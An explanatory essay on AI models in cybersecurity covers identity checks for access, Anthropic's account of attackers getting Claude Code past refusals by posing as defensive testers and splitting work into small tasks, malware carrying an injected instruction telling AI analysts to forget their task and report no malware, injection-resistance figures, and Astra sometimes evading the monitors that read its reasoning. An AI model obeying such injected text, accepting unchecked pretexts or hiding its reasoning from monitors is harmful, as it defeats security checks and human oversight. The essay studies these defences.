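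Institutions have an easier route to verification. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, at half price. That saves time, but an insider or anyone using a stolen account would benefit from the same trust. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, it invites applications from nonprofits and volunteers who maintain free software, but warns that applying guarantees neither funding nor access.

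In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people ask for help with an exploit, and 10 of them are attackers. The check verifies 200 of the honest users, and one attacker passes it with fake documents. The developer helps these 201 people and refuses the other 799, of whom 790 are honest.

Suppose that helping an attacker does R times as much harm as refusing an honest user. Refusing the unverified group is worthwhile if 9R is greater than 790, which means R must be above about 88. Helping the verified group is worthwhile only if R is below 200. The identity check is therefore useful when R is between about 88 and 200. At lower values the developer should help everybody, and at higher values the developer should help nobody.

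A more capable model makes each attacker more dangerous, but its refusals also do more harm to honest defenders. The stricter default for Astra therefore makes sense only if the harm from attackers has grown faster than the harm from refusals. OpenAI's figures for completed and refused requests can't show whether it has, because they don't measure either harm.

The burden is also heavier for some people than for others. A bank can supply company records and a lawyer's signature, while a student who has found a flaw in a hospital's website may have neither. The general version of Astra can still help her repair code, but she may need a working demonstration to convince the hospital that the flaw is real.

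### Attackers who claimed to be testers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work.

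Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, so the operators pretended to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. They also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. Claude therefore treated attackers as friends because of a claim that nobody had checked. A security test differs from a break-in because the target's owner has agreed to it, and the text of a request can't prove that agreement.

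The sustained activity eventually exposed the operators. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is 1.2 times as likely as an honest user to send each request. After one request, the probability that the user is an attacker is about 0.1 percent. If 40 such requests count as independent evidence, the ratios multiply to about 1,470, and the probability rises to about 60 percent.

Real requests are not independent, and honest testers, like attackers, send long series of them. Looking at more of an account's history can therefore catch attackers sooner, but it may also flag more testers. OpenAI did this with Astra by extending its safeguards to look across conversations.

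Anthropic banned the accounts and improved the classifiers that look for hacking. A ban labels an account as hostile, so an operator who opens a new one becomes unknown again unless the company can connect the two. An identity check would make this harder, because getting false papers or a stolen account takes some effort, while anyone can claim to be someone else. A state-sponsored group could probably obtain either. Anthropic is the only source for most of these details, and it could see only what the group did with Anthropic's model.

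### A file with a message for its judge

In June 2025, somebody in the Netherlands uploaded a piece of malware to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. The malware contained text telling any AI model that might analyse it to forget its earlier instructions, take on a different task and report that it had found no malware. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection.

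The attempt to make AI systems declare the malware harmless did not work. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a test in which two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, ignored the new instructions and continued their analysis. According to Computing's *New malware discovered that tries to manipulate AI into declaring it harmless*, an AI analysis system belonging to Check Point, an Israeli security company, labelled the file malicious and noted the attempt to influence it.

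Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls this the first documented case of its kind. The attempt's failure is weak evidence that AI analysts are safe, because the passage was clumsy and the program containing it seemed unfinished. Check Point's researchers expect more and better attempts. After security companies began testing files in sandboxes, malware authors developed hundreds of ways to avoid detection there.

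A language model is open to this kind of attack because it receives its instructions and the evidence as one continuous text, from which it calculates what should come next. SpamBayes only counts words, so adding "this email is harmless" to an email changes just a few counts. The text given to Qwen3Guard begins with the task and the safety rules, followed by the conversation to be judged, which sits between two markers, and then the required answer format.

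The markers around the evidence are also text. A model can be trained to judge what is between them without following instructions in it, but this is only a strong tendency. The model must process the words of the evidence to understand them, so they still affect the calculation that produces the verdict.

The passage in the malware was an attempted label reset. If it had worked, the model would have abandoned its task, ignored whatever it had found in the code, and labelled the file friendly. An injected instruction can succeed without making the file look more benign, unlike the text that Skylight used against Cylance.

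### Defences and their measured results

Designers can limit what a misled model can do. One version of Qwen3Guard reads an answer as the chatbot writes it and calculates probabilities for the three labels, without writing any text. Hidden instructions might still change the label, but they can't make this version do anything else. Check Point's researchers worried more about AI analysts with permission to run commands, because a successful injection could then do much more than produce a wrong verdict.

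Another defence is to treat an attempt to manipulate the model as evidence that the request or file is hostile. Check Point's system did this, and Qwen3Guard's rules include a category for requests that try to override a chatbot's instructions. However, a security bulletin that quotes a manipulative passage may then look hostile, like the spam that one friend forwards to another in Robinson's example. Somebody could also hide such a passage in an honest competitor's document to get it wrongly labelled a foe.

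Developers also train models on attacks. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to invent malicious instructions, so that a model can learn to resist them while still doing its legitimate work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted instructions hidden in outside material, such as a web page, 99.79 percent of the time, up from 96.23 percent. It resisted users' direct attempts to override the developer's instructions 99.99 percent of the time.

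In the first result, failures fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, roughly one eighteenth of the earlier rate, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 0.21 percent chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 19 percent, compared with 98 percent at the earlier rate. After 1,000 attempts it is about 88 percent. Similar attempts would succeed or fail together, so the true figure could be lower.

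OpenAI ran these tests itself and generated the attacks with the same approach it used in training, so an attacker with a different approach might do better. The tests measured whether hidden text could divert an AI agent from its work, so they don't show how often a model would clear a malicious file.

In a jailbreak, a user tries to talk a model into giving forbidden help. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that it had kept out of training. In a separate set of hacking-related tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, although OpenAI runs further filters around the model.

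Some of those filters examine a model's internal calculations instead of reading the request as text. A hidden instruction cannot directly instruct such a filter, but it might change the calculations enough to avoid detection, as small changes to an image can fool a recogniser. OpenAI added these filters with GPT-5.6, and *Path to Astra* gives no separate results for them.

Other monitors read Astra's written reasoning as it works and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. These monitors rely on evidence written by the model they are checking. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, even on tasks that involved sabotage.
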